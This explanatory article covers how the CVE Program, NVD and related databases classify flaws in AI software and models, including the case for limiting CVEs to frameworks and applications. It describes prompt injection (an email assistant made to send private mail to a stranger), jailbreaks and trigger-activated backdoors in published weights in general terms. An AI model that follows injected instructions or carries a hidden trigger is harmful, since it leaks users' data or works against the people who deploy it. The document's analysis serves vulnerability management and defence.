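# How vulnerability databases classify AI software flaws and model weaknesses

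## What vulnerability databases record, and which AI flaws are in dispute

A vulnerability database is a public list of known security flaws in software and hardware. Each entry has an identifier, a description of the flaw and, usually, the products and versions that contain it. Most of the industry uses the CVE ID (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) as a shared identifier, which consists of a prefix, a year and a number, as in CVE-2026-7482. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, runs the CVE Program under contract to the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

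Software that runs AI models has bugs like any other software, and vulnerability databases list them in the usual way. Flaws in the models themselves are harder to classify. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of learned numbers, so when a chatbot produces something its developer trained it to refuse, programmers can't trace the failure to a faulty line of code. Security specialists disagree over whether such a failure is a vulnerability as the databases use the term. The answer affects which AI failures a company's security tools can warn about and which are counted in statistics.

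### Why flaws have names

Before the CVE list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, vendors and databases each used their own labels, and one flaw could have a dozen names (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). An administrator who received two warnings could not easily tell whether they were about the same flaw. A shared ID solves that problem but very little else, and it does not indicate how severe the flaw is.

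The list now has more than 300,000 entries and is growing fast, largely because researchers use AI to find bugs. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. That forecast already looks low, because the data firm Craci, which Rijo cites, counted 81,927 by 20 October, or 281 a day.

A weakness is a type of mistake, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. A vulnerability is a case of that mistake in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as a case where a product has at least one weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which is especially relevant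 to AI models. An exploit is the code or method an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability.

An incident is an event that harmed someone or nearly did, and it need not involve a vulnerability. The AI Incident Database, a community archive of harms involving AI, includes a case in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. The database contained 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). A vulnerability can also exist in a product for years without causing an incident.

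### One flaw, from report to scanner

Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own machine. Dor Attias of the security company Cyera reported a flaw in it on 2 February 2026, according to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. A model file lists the sizes of its blocks of numbers, and Ollama did not check them. If a listed size was too large, the server read past the end of the block into neighbouring memory, which could hold passwords for other services or pieces of other users' conversations.

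The flaw then needed an ID. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these, each within a stated scope. In August 2026 there were more than 530 CNAs, most of them software vendors that number flaws in their own products. The CNA whose scope fits best has the first chance to assign an ID. If it declines, or does not respond within 72 hours after someone makes the flaw public, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, directs another CNA to number it. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort for its products. MITRE will take a request from the person who found the flaw if the supplier is unwilling to make one or does not answer.

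In this case the ID came from Echo, a CNA that does not make Ollama. Its entry, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), dates public disclosure to 25 February and links to the fix and to the release notes for the corrected version, 0.17.1. Echo reserved the ID on 30 April and published the CVE Record on 4 May. For the 68 days between disclosure and publication, anyone who relied on CVE IDs to learn what needed updating had no entry for this flaw. Cyera's own advisory, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), came out the day after the record and reported that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

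Echo recorded the details defenders need: the product, the affected versions (everything before 0.17.1), the source files at fault, a description and some stopgaps for people who could not upgrade at once. It also filed the flaw under CWE-125, "Out-of-bounds Read". The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, so the same CWE number appears on flaws in unrelated products, and analysts can use it to see which mistakes programmers keep making.

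Echo scored the flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions into a number from 0 to 10. An attacker could reach the flaw over a network without logging in and without any action by a victim. The effect on confidentiality and availability was high, but there was none on integrity, meaning the attacker could not alter data. Echo's score is 9.1 ("critical") under version 3.1 of the formula and 8.8 ("high") under version 4.0. The software company Red Hat uses its own scale and rates the flaw "Important" on its *CVE-2026-7482* page. People can rate severity differently in this way while clearly referring to the same flaw.

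The record then went to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. It arrived 38 minutes after publication, according to the timestamps in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that NVD staff "enrich" a record by reading the references, assigning a CWE type, adding a CVSS score if there is none and attaching a standard product name that machines can match. A second staff member checks the result.

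NIST staff no longer enrich every record. They enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but could not keep up with CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in a defined class of critical software (NIST, 2026). The rest stay in the database, labeled "lowest priority". The staff did analyze the Ollama flaw, but a flaw in an obscure machine learning library might wait indefinitely.

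*Make Sense of It All* (2026), by BaseFortify, a firm that sells vulnerability monitoring, describes the last step, in which a company matches CVEs to its own software. The company keeps an inventory, where one employee may have typed "Google Chrome" and another "Chrome Browser". The scanner converts both to one standard name, looks up the CVEs for that name and compares version numbers. Where NVD has supplied no standard name, the scanner can use the product and version range in the CVE Record itself. A company with Ollama 0.16 would see an alert, which would disappear after an upgrade to 0.17.1.

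This test is crude. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so many installations of old versions were in little danger from outside. But the test takes little effort, and a computer can run it on thousands of products at once. It requires a product name and a range of affected versions, and it is most useful when a fixed version is available.

Three other databases matter for AI software. The GitHub Advisory Database, run by the code-hosting company GitHub, collects security advisories for software packages and gives each an identifier beginning with GHSA. A flaw may therefore have both a GHSA identifier and a CVE ID, which the database links. Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) is both a shared record format and a database that links flaws to package versions or specific code changes. OSV's entry for the Ollama flaw, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), is converted from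 the CVE Record. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a volunteer-run collection of AI failures that covers bias and poor performance as well as security. It is much smaller than the others, with 40 vulnerability entries and 10 reports when Krawczyk and colleagues checked.

### Five example flaws

The Ollama flaw is a memory bug in a model server, caused by ordinary code that lacked a length check. Ollama's developers added the check, and users can find out whether they are affected by looking at their version number. vLLM, another model server, had a similar bug with a more complicated origin. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), PyTorch, a library that vLLM depends on, had begun to leave certain safety checks off by default, so malformed input could crash the server or possibly let an attacker run code on it. It is debatable which project was to blame, but vLLM's developers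 fixed the bug in version 0.11.1, so users can again check their version number to see whether they are affected.

Some model file formats allow code to run when a file is loaded. Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models, can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a program that opens the file may carry out those instructions. Someone who loads a downloaded model can therefore end up running a stranger's code. The flaw lies in the library or application that opens untrusted files without effective restrictions. Its maintainers can tighten the restrictions or move to a format that stores only data. As with the memory bug, users check the version of the loading software, but that will not tell them whether a file they already loaded was malicious.

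Prompt injection can leak data only when the model is part of an application. Suppose an email assistant can read a user's mailbox and send messages. A stranger's email contains text that the model treats as an instruction, and the assistant sends private mail to the stranger. The model failed to distinguish the user's instructions from the text it was reading, but the leak also required someone to give the assistant both access to the mailbox and the ability to send messages. The application's developer can remove either one, or make the assistant ask before it sends anything. The model's developer can train the model to follow such text less often, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Users may be able to tell from the version number whether an assistant installed on their own machine is affected, but if it runs on a company's servers, they depend on the company to tell them.

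A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. It defeats a learned tendency to refuse, which is spread across the model's weights. The developer can make jailbreaks harder by training the model further or putting a filter in front of it, but when one wording stops working, a similar one often still works. It is also unclear who counts as affected, because the user wanted the answer and any harm may fall on people who have never used the model. A business that has built a product on the model can test known jailbreaks against it, but passing those tests is weak evidence that it will resist untried wordings, and the provider may later change the model without giving it a new version number.

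The fifth example is a backdoor in published weights. Someone trains or alters a model so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants, such as writing insecure code. They then publish the weights. The code that runs the model may have no flaws. The publisher can withdraw the weights and issue a clean set, if they are honest and have one, and the hosting site can remove the file. Neither can remove copies people have already downloaded or models others have built from them. Users can compare their file with a known bad one, provided that somebody has identified it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger.

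### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone objects to CVE IDs for the memory bug or the loading flaw. Both are mistakes in code that somebody maintains, and a scanner can identify the affected software by name and version. The harm from prompt injection depends on the application. The same hostile text that empties a mailbox through an email assistant may only spoil a summary in a chat window with no access to private data. If an ID is assigned, it therefore fits the assistant better than the model inside it.

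Whether jailbreaks and backdoors count as vulnerabilities is disputed. Under the CVE rules, a CNA may not reject a flaw solely because the technology is AI, but the rules leave open whether a model's failure to refuse a request violates a "security policy" or only shows that the safeguard is imperfect. The case for backdoors appears stronger, because someone has tampered with something that other people install, and the rules let CNAs treat products modified to be malicious as vulnerabilities. It is less clear that a file of weights is a product under those rules, or that a model trained with a backdoor from the start was "modified".

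The dispute stems from a disagreement about what an ID is for. If IDs mainly let people confirm they are discussing the same problem, a jailbreak or a poisoned model could need one as much as any bug did in 1999. But if they mainly tell a company which of its machines to update, an ID for a jailbreak may give the scanner nothing to match and the company nothing to install.

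## The CVE rules and the AI working group's attempts to apply them

CNAs settle cases like these under the CNA Operational Rules. The CVE Program's Board approved the current version, 4.2.0, on 20 August 2026, and it took effect five days later. AI appears in it only once, in a rule that forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign an ID based solely on the type of technology. Since 2024 a working group has tried to write more specific guidance on AI. It has circulated drafts, but none have become part of the rules.

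The ban on deciding by technology dates from version 4.0 of the rules, which took effect in August 2024. Art Manion and Kent Landfield presented that version to CNAs at a workshop two months later. A CNA can still decide that a reported jailbreak is not a vulnerability, so the CVE Program (2024) notes on their session overstate the change when they summarize it as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

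### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE rules use MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations, and MAY for choices left to the CNA. Most of the rules that apply to AI models use SHOULD or MAY, so two CNAs can treat the same jailbreak differently without either breaking a rule.

The definition of a vulnerability has two parts, one about exploitable weaknesses and one about violations of a security policy. Because only a semicolon joins them, it is unclear whether a flaw must meet both. An ordinary bug usually does. A jailbreak may meet only the second, and only if a model's refusals count as a security policy. The rules capitalize officially defined terms, such as Product, but not "security policy," and they leave CNAs to judge whether one has been violated.

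Under the CVE rules, a CNA should not count behaviour as a vulnerability unless it affects security, for example by giving an attacker more access or making a target less available. It should count insecure default settings, especially surprising or poorly documented ones. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for when a supplier denies it.

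The CVE rule most relevant to jailbreaks changed in August 2026. Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, bypassing a detection system did not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to. The current wording says a CNA should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques", except where the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The revision history lists this as a clarification, but the new wording puts less emphasis on what the vendor promised and more on how well the technique works. Vendors' claims still carry some weight, because the violation of a security "claim" remains on the list of factors to consider.

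CNAs must not count general-purpose malicious code, such as an ordinary virus, as a vulnerability. They may recognize new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. The rules give the example of products that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted and now often don't. A CNA could conceivably argue the same about AI models if users come to rely on refusals as they now rely on encryption.

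### Assigning and counting IDs

Once a CNA has found a vulnerability, it should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. A fix need not exist. The CVE Record must name at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, and link to at least one public source. A CNA can identify the affected product by versions or by dates.

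The number of IDs to assign depends mainly on whether the flaws are "independently fixable", meaning roughly that a developer could fix one without fixing the others. If so, each flaw should get its own ID. If the CNA isn't sure, it should assign just one. Products that contain the same faulty code share an ID.

A separate rule covers products that are vulnerable because of the way they use another product or a specification. If there is a secure way to use it, each product known to use it insecurely must have its own CVE ID. If there is no secure way, a single ID covers them all. If the CNA doesn't know whether there is a secure way, it should give each product its own ID.

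### Who decides, and how others can object

A Root takes over when a CNA refuses to assign an ID to a flaw that is already public. For a flaw that is not yet public, the next step depends on why the CNA refused. If the CNA thinks there is no vulnerability, the requester has to start a dispute. If the CNA accepts that there is a vulnerability but won't assign an ID, the requester can go to the CNA of last resort, or assign the ID directly if the requester is a CNA with a suitable scope. The 72-hour deadlines apply only to public flaws, so researchers have some reason to publish a report that a vendor has rejected.

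Anyone can dispute a decision or the content of a record. Under an earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the objector had to send written reasons to the CNA, ideally with evidence such as engineering findings. That version also required a CNA of last resort to consult a vendor that was itself a CNA before assigning a CVE ID to a flaw in that vendor's product. *CNA Rules*, a page by VulDB, a vulnerability database also bound by the rules, dates the current policy to 2 July 2025.

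The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe one such case, in which a vendor CNA and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, disagreed about whether a reported flaw was a vulnerability. The second CNA took the dispute to MITRE, which acts as a top-level Root, and MITRE put the two in contact. The second CNA eventually published a record.

If a disagreement over a record is never resolved, the CNA can leave the record in place with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), some participants at a Board meeting on 1 October 2025 wanted a panel with several perspectives to make final rulings on permanently disputed records. Others thought it more useful to show both positions and let users decide.

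A CNA that still can't decide whether to assign an ID after a good-faith effort should assign one, so that people can identify and discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then forms about issues of that kind, the program must consider changing its rules or guidance. This tie-breaker reflects the older idea of an ID as a shared name, and it favours giving IDs to doubtful AI cases.

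### The five example flaws under the rules

The Ollama memory bug passes every test, and one missing check caused it, so it gets one ID. The vLLM bug is a little harder to classify because PyTorch had left safety checks off by default. vLLM's developers fixed the problem on their side, which showed that there was a secure way to use PyTorch, so vLLM needed its own ID. Someone could also have sought an ID for PyTorch by arguing that the default was surprising or poorly documented.

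The rules apply in much the same way to the flaw in loading model files. Applications have secure ways to load a model, so each one that opens untrusted pickle files without protection should get an ID. Pickle itself is less likely to get one, because its dangers are well known and a CNA may decide that a well-documented default is not a vulnerability. A malicious model file normally gets no ID either if the code in it is general-purpose malware, even though the file causes the harm.

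The email assistant also passes the security test, because a stranger ends up with private mail. It is less clear how many IDs prompt injection should have. The assistant is vulnerable because of the way it uses a language model, so the answer depends on whether any application can use one securely with untrusted text. If one can, for example by asking the user before it sends anything, then each assistant that lacks such a safeguard must have its own ID. If none can, a single ID would cover them all, but it would describe language models in general and scanners couldn't use it. Experts may well disagree about which is true, but a CNA that is unsure should give each application a separate ID.

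It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the CVE rules. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon has not read another user's data, altered anything or taken a service down. To assign an ID, a CNA would have to treat the developer's ban on such answers as a security policy, which it could do because the definition covers implicit policies. But by the same reasoning, a misspelled swear word that gets past an online forum's filter could also qualify, and hardly anyone would want a CVE ID for that.

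If the bypass rule applies, it counts against assigning an ID. A separate filter that looks for dangerous requests is clearly a detection technique. Refusal training is harder to classify because it has a similar purpose, but the model doesn't check for an attack in a separate step. If the rule does cover refusal training, a single successful jailbreak should not count as a vulnerability. A researcher could reply that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective if any simple rewording defeats it. By that argument, the case for an ID would be stronger for a trivial jailbreak of a badly protected model than for one that took experts months to find in a well-protected model, even though users of the second model might have more reason to want a warning.

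Counting jailbreaks would also be awkward. Thousands of wordings may work on one model. If the developer would deal with them all in the same round of training, they are one vulnerability, and a CNA that can't tell whether it would should also assign only one ID. Each model could end up with a single record that amounts to "people can jailbreak this model", which would be true of most models and would rarely become out of date.

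Whether the backdoor qualifies for an ID depends largely on when the attacker acted. If someone tampers with a well-known model and publishes the altered copy, it fits the rule on products modified to become malicious, and a CNA may assign an ID. If the publisher trained the backdoor in from the start, the model looks more like deliberately malicious code, which a CNA must not count as a vulnerability if it is general-purpose. But a backdoored model that otherwise does useful work isn't a typical virus, so that rule may not apply. The two models could behave identically, and their users would have the same need to know. It is also unclear whether models built on the backdoored weights would share an ID with the original, because products share an ID if they share "vulnerable code" and the rules leave open whether weights are code.

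### How the working group began

CVE Board members started working through examples of this kind in spring 2024, when they met after VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability management, and spent part of the day on AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 17 April, they applied the draft of version 4.0 to examples of AI "vulnerabilities" (the quotation marks are in the notes) and concluded that there was no reason not to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models. This conclusion left open which behaviours of a language model are vulnerabilities.

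One participant offered to write a blog post on which AI flaws were in scope. By June the Board had a draft from a VulnCon guest and wanted a series of posts and a temporary working group, according to the CVE Program's notes for 12 June. The CWE board had already set up a separate AI group. The first CVE post was out by 10 July, when the new working group told the Board it was working out the program's "swim lanes" for AI, according to that day's notes.

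In August the group was meeting every second Monday. Its members were trying to distinguish flaws that should get CVE IDs from problems with data, because many of the AI issues they saw concerned data, according to the CVE Program's notes for 7 August. Two weeks later a Board member asked whether the Board had voted to create the group, as its procedures required, and it apparently had not. The group had started as a couple of extra meetings after VulnCon and then begun to meet regularly. The Board asked for a draft charter to vote on, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 21 August.

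At that meeting the group described four questions it was considering:

- How should the program handle flaws in AI tools?
- Is poor output from an AI product a vulnerability?
- If a company uses a model trained for one field, such as medicine, in another field and gets bad results, is that a vulnerability?
- How can a record identify the affected version of a service that its provider changes every day, or more often?

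The group regarded the question about tools as straightforward, since CNAs already knew how to handle flaws in software products. The rules also largely answer the questions about poor output and use in the wrong field. If a company uses a medical model for business problems, the model's bad advice may do harm, but no attacker gains access and no service goes down. Unless the mistake breaks a security policy, a CNA should not call it a vulnerability.

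The question about constantly changing services is more practical. CNAs can use dates instead of version numbers, and someone at the meeting noted that the program already faced similar problems with cloud services. Jailbreaks and backdoors don't appear by name in any of the four questions, although the rules are least clear about them.

The group had reason to hurry because CNAs of last resort kept getting the same kinds of questions about AI. It wanted to collect those cases as a basis for policy. It also planned a second blog post but told the Board it wasn't ready to publish one.

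### The survey and the drafts

By December 2024 the group had 30 members, though attendance varied. At a Board meeting on 11 December, one member said it was urgent to define which AI flaws CVE covers. Without clear guidelines, outside organisations might set the scope themselves and apply it inconsistently, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024). The Board asked for a timeline for completing the group's findings and recommendations by the Board's first meeting in January.

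A guidance document was still in preparation on 8 January, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Board members agreed that a blog post should explain the group's findings, partly so that formal guidance would not come as a surprise. They also wanted more varied membership and meeting times that suited people outside the United States.

The group had meanwhile surveyed its members on what was "CVE-able" in AI, asking for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The notes contain no figures, so readers can't tell whether members split over jailbreaks, prompt injection or something else. The word "surprisingly" may not have come from a member, because program staff used Microsoft's Copilot to produce first drafts of the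 notes, which they then reviewed. Still, members evidently disagreed, even though they had volunteered to work on the question and could consult the same rules.

Vocabulary may have been part of the trouble, as the group was trying to agree on how models, systems, architecture and parameters differ. A report of "a vulnerability in an AI" could concern the weights, the program that runs them or the product that includes both, and each may have a different supplier.

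A working draft of the guidance was in circulation by 28 May 2025, according to that day's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) from the CVE Program. The group's leaders were combining comments from the community and arranging a joint session with the program's Quality Working Group to define tags for AI-related records. The proposed tags would be built into the record format and would let people find existing AI-related records without guessing at keywords, but they would not settle whether a jailbreak deserves an ID. The current rules contain tags for disputed records, products that no longer get fixes and hosted services, but none for AI.

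By 1 October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It was meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs, and it focused on problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group stressed to the Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. This is compatible with the spring 2024 conclusion, because a program can allow IDs for flaws in models and still expect to assign few. The chip maker NVIDIA goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that models should not get CVE IDs at all.

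Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits. Putting case studies of CVE assignments on the program's website, with CNAs contributing examples, also had broad support. Worked examples might help CNAs more than another definition would, since CNAs disagree about the existing one.

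Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, reports in *No CVE, no problem?* that the group also reached an early conclusion about prompt injection. Cases that only get past a detection system would generally not qualify for an ID, but those that produce a familiar security weakness, such as exposed personal data, could. On that view the email assistant would qualify, and a chat window that produces a spoiled summary probably would not. This fits the rules well, but the only source is one vendor's account of a discussion, and CNAs do not have to follow it.

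### What the program has published since

A search of cve.org and of Board minutes from 2026 found no published playbook and no second blog post. It also didn't find the text of the first post, which is known only from the minutes. This isn't conclusive, because the minutes are brief and the group may have published something under another name or still be working on it. The Board revised the rules in August 2026, but the listed changes include nothing specific to AI.

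After a workshop for CNAs in autumn 2025, AI-related vulnerabilities were still among the topics participants wanted covered in more depth, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 29 October. At that meeting, however, the Board asked the AI working group to look into a different problem, the growing number of poor or unconfirmed reports that CNAs were receiving, some of them written with the help of AI.

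That problem dominated the program's public discussion of AI in 2026. According to the CVE Program (2026) notes, more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on 30 July about flaws that AI finds in software, and speakers discussed duplicate reports, false alarms and overworked open-source maintainers. The first item on the Board's agenda on 19 August, the day before it approved the new rules, was a pilot that lets AI companies number flaws they discover. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that meeting do not mention the playbook.

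## The case for limiting CVE IDs to frameworks and applications

On 1 October 2025, the AI working group told the CVE Board that most AI issues arise in applications of models. NVIDIA had gone much further in an article published shortly before, arguing that CVE IDs should be assigned to applications and frameworks (the software that loads and runs models), and almost never to the models themselves.

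### Two tests for a model CVE

The argument starts from NVIDIA's description of a model as a mathematical system stored in a static file, which does nothing until a framework loads it. The file can't check a password, limit how many questions someone asks or send an email. Other code does those things, and that is where a developer can add a safeguard.

According to NVIDIA, most proposed model CVEs fall into one of three groups. Some describe a bug in the surrounding software, and the ID should go to that software instead. Others concern tampering with weights, datasets or the sites that host them, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain security, meaning checks on where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as bias or memorized training data, which NVIDIA says falls outside the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

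For any particular case, NVIDIA asks two questions:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it, or would the ID only restate an attack that works on all models?

It thinks the answer to both is nearly always no.

A practical reason to limit CVE IDs to frameworks and applications is that the IDs create work. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if models received them. Several of these researchers were at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports. They noted that many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and that in practice "known" means having a CVE ID. At the time,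 an attacker who knew how a model was defended could defeat any model, so every released model would have open IDs for an unknown length of time. Most would probably also have "critical" severity scores, because CVSS assumes a reasonable worst case and people use the same model in many settings. Security teams could therefore face urgent tasks that nobody knew how to complete. The researchers did see some benefit, since the open IDs would prompt people to think carefully before relying on a model for security.

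NVIDIA has a commercial stake in the question, but its interests are mixed. It publishes the Nemotron models, which had more than 50 million downloads in the year to April 2026, and the NeMo tools for training and customizing models, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). Its proposal would spare Nemotron, but not NeMo, from most CVE IDs. The company also maintains *garak*, a free testing tool that it describes as an "LLM vulnerability scanner", even though it objects to the term "model vulnerabilities". But garak also tests for hallucinations, which hardly anyone would want to give CVE IDs.

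### Five kinds of attack

Weight extraction fits the argument best. An attacker sends a hosted model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights or train an imitation. Spring and colleagues point out that the copy can be almost exact in special cases. NVIDIA blames services that allow unrestricted queries or return too much detail, such as the model's numerical scores for each possible next word. The operator can limit the queries and the detail without changing the model, and customers have nothing to patch.

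Leaks of training data are harder to blame on the application. An attacker may work out whether a person's record was in the training data, or get the model to repeat parts of that data. NVIDIA says the model is behaving as expected, and recommends that operators monitor queries or use differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any single record can influence the results. But it also attributes these attacks partly to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Overfitting is a fault of a particular training run and is worse in some models than others. Developers usually apply differential privacy during training, so a company that builds an application on a finished model can't add it.

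The third group is adversarial inputs, which make a model give a wrong or forbidden answer. Tiny changes to a picture of a stop sign can make a vision model label it a speed limit sign, and jailbreaks can get forbidden answers from language models. In both cases, NVIDIA says that the model "applies its parameters as trained" and that the application failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

On malicious model files, NVIDIA is mostly defending existing practice, which attributes the pickle flaw to the software that opens the file. NVIDIA treats lambda layers the same way. These parts of a model can contain ordinary code, so an attacker's code may run whenever the model processes an input.

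However, a published model often includes more than weights. NVIDIA (2026) tells users of Nemotron 3 Super to download a Python file from the model's page, and its sample vLLM command turns on an option that lets code supplied with a model run. A bug in such code would be an ordinary software flaw, but the model's publisher would have to fix it. A rule that limits IDs to "frameworks and applications" would need to cover that code too.

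Poisoned training data is the fifth kind, and the only one for which NVIDIA thinks a model might need its own ID.

### The comparison with SQL injection

NVIDIA supports its position by comparing models to databases. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a site builds its queries by pasting in whatever visitors type, a visitor can type some SQL and the database will run it. In "blind" SQL injection, the site never displays the stolen data, but it responds differently depending on whether the answer to an attacker's question is yes or no. An attacker can ask whether a password starts with a letter before M, narrow it down, and eventually extract everything one bit at a time. The database has worked as intended and the mistake is in the website's code, so the website should get the CVE ID.

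This is a good description of weight extraction, where each answer reveals a little about the weights and the service should have limited the questions. It is less accurate for prompt injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that developers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately so that it can never run as a command. But a language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

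A web developer who leaves a site open to SQL injection has neglected a safe method. The developer of an email assistant has no equivalent method to use, which weakens the case for blaming the application.

Still, most of David C's advice is for application developers, which supports NVIDIA's argument. David C advises them to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and to give a model only an outsider's privileges when it reads that outsider's text. An email assistant built this way could not send private mail while reading a stranger's message. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer may have to do without a language model.

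The comparison also leaves out that databases have vulnerabilities of their own. If a database lets one user read another's tables despite its access controls, the flaw gets a CVE ID because the database has failed to do something its makers said it would do, and a model's developer can make such promises too.

### Does "behaving as designed" settle the matter?

A model that applies its parameters as trained could still be faulty, just as Ollama was faulty when it ran its code as written and read past the end of a block of memory. Behaviour is a fault if the developer didn't intend it, as when a model trained to refuse requests for help with weapons helps anyway. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability, because they get around constraints the developer put there.

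The CVE Program's dispute policy lists a vendor's belief that its technology is "behaving as intended" as one example of how a dispute can arise, so that belief does not decide the outcome by itself. Under the program's rules on physical attacks, a CNA should not normally treat a product as vulnerable because someone holding the device can tamper with it. But the CNA should do so if the product has a specific defence, such as deleting the user's data after several failed logins, and an attacker can get around it. A developer who advertises a model's refusals has arguably made a similar claim that the product has a specific defence.

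One stronger argument for NVIDIA's view than "it works as designed" is that refusal training only makes certain answers less likely, so a jailbreak bypasses an imperfect safeguard, which CNAs should not normally count as a vulnerability. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took a similar position after CERT/CC notified it of jailbreaks reported by two researchers, calling the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability" (Cullen, 2025).

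Another reply is that the first test requires a security property to be violated, and a forbidden answer alone may not violate one. This reply holds even if everyone agrees that the model malfunctioned. But it relies on NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition, which mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability. The summary leaves out the part about security policies, under which a jailbreak might count as a vulnerability.

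Jailbreaks can be reported and handled outside CVE. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* proposes a separate clearinghouse that would evaluate reports and pass them to the affected companies. OpenAI (2025) already separates model safety issues from the flaws to which it assigns CVE IDs.

### Weaknesses that all models share

NVIDIA's second test treats two conditions as one: that a problem is unique to one model and that an ID would help the model's users. An ID can help those users even if the problem also affects other models.

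An advisory that CERT/CC published in March 2020 illustrates what NVIDIA wants to avoid. It warns that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can make it give any answer. The advisory lists no vendors because it describes a general problem, not a flaw in a particular product. It suggests training on hostile examples and adding general layers of protection, but gives no specific fix. A company that reads it learns that image classifiers, including its own, are probably vulnerable.

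The CVE rules don't exclude such a case. Spring and colleagues, some of whom had written the advisory, checked it against the rules of the time and found that it seemed to deserve a single ID, since no secure way to use gradient descent was known. Several of them and their fellow analysts still thought it would fit better in CWE, as a type of weakness. CVE-2004-2761 was a precedent for an ID. It covers MD5, an algorithm for fingerprinting data that attackers had learned to defeat. But people who relied on neural networks had no safer alternative, unlike MD5 users, who could switch to a stronger algorithm.

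A shared type of weakness need not rule out an ID for one product. Many programs read past the end of a block of memory, and each bug gets its own ID. Spring and colleagues discuss a printed T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known person detectors. An ID for the algorithm could carry only general advice, but an ID for these two models could include advice to use infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. They also consider a trained model "fairly clearly a product".

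NVIDIA's defenders could reply that a memory bug goes away once someone adds the missing check, while a detector retrained to recognize one T-shirt might fail on the next. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, also points out that users of hosted models often can't see which version they have and may not be able to reproduce a flaw after the provider has dealt with it. These are good reasons not to give individual jailbreaks CVE IDs, but they are weaker if a downloadable model repeats one company's customer records, because the publisher could remove the records, retrain the model and release a new version.

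NVIDIA's usefulness condition is also stricter than the CVE Program's rules. NVIDIA wants an ID to help users fix something, but under those rules a CNA should assign an ID if a vulnerability requires "action or risk assessment" by people other than the supplier, whether or not a fix exists. For example, a hospital that learned that a model leaks records might decide not to use it.

### What an application can fix

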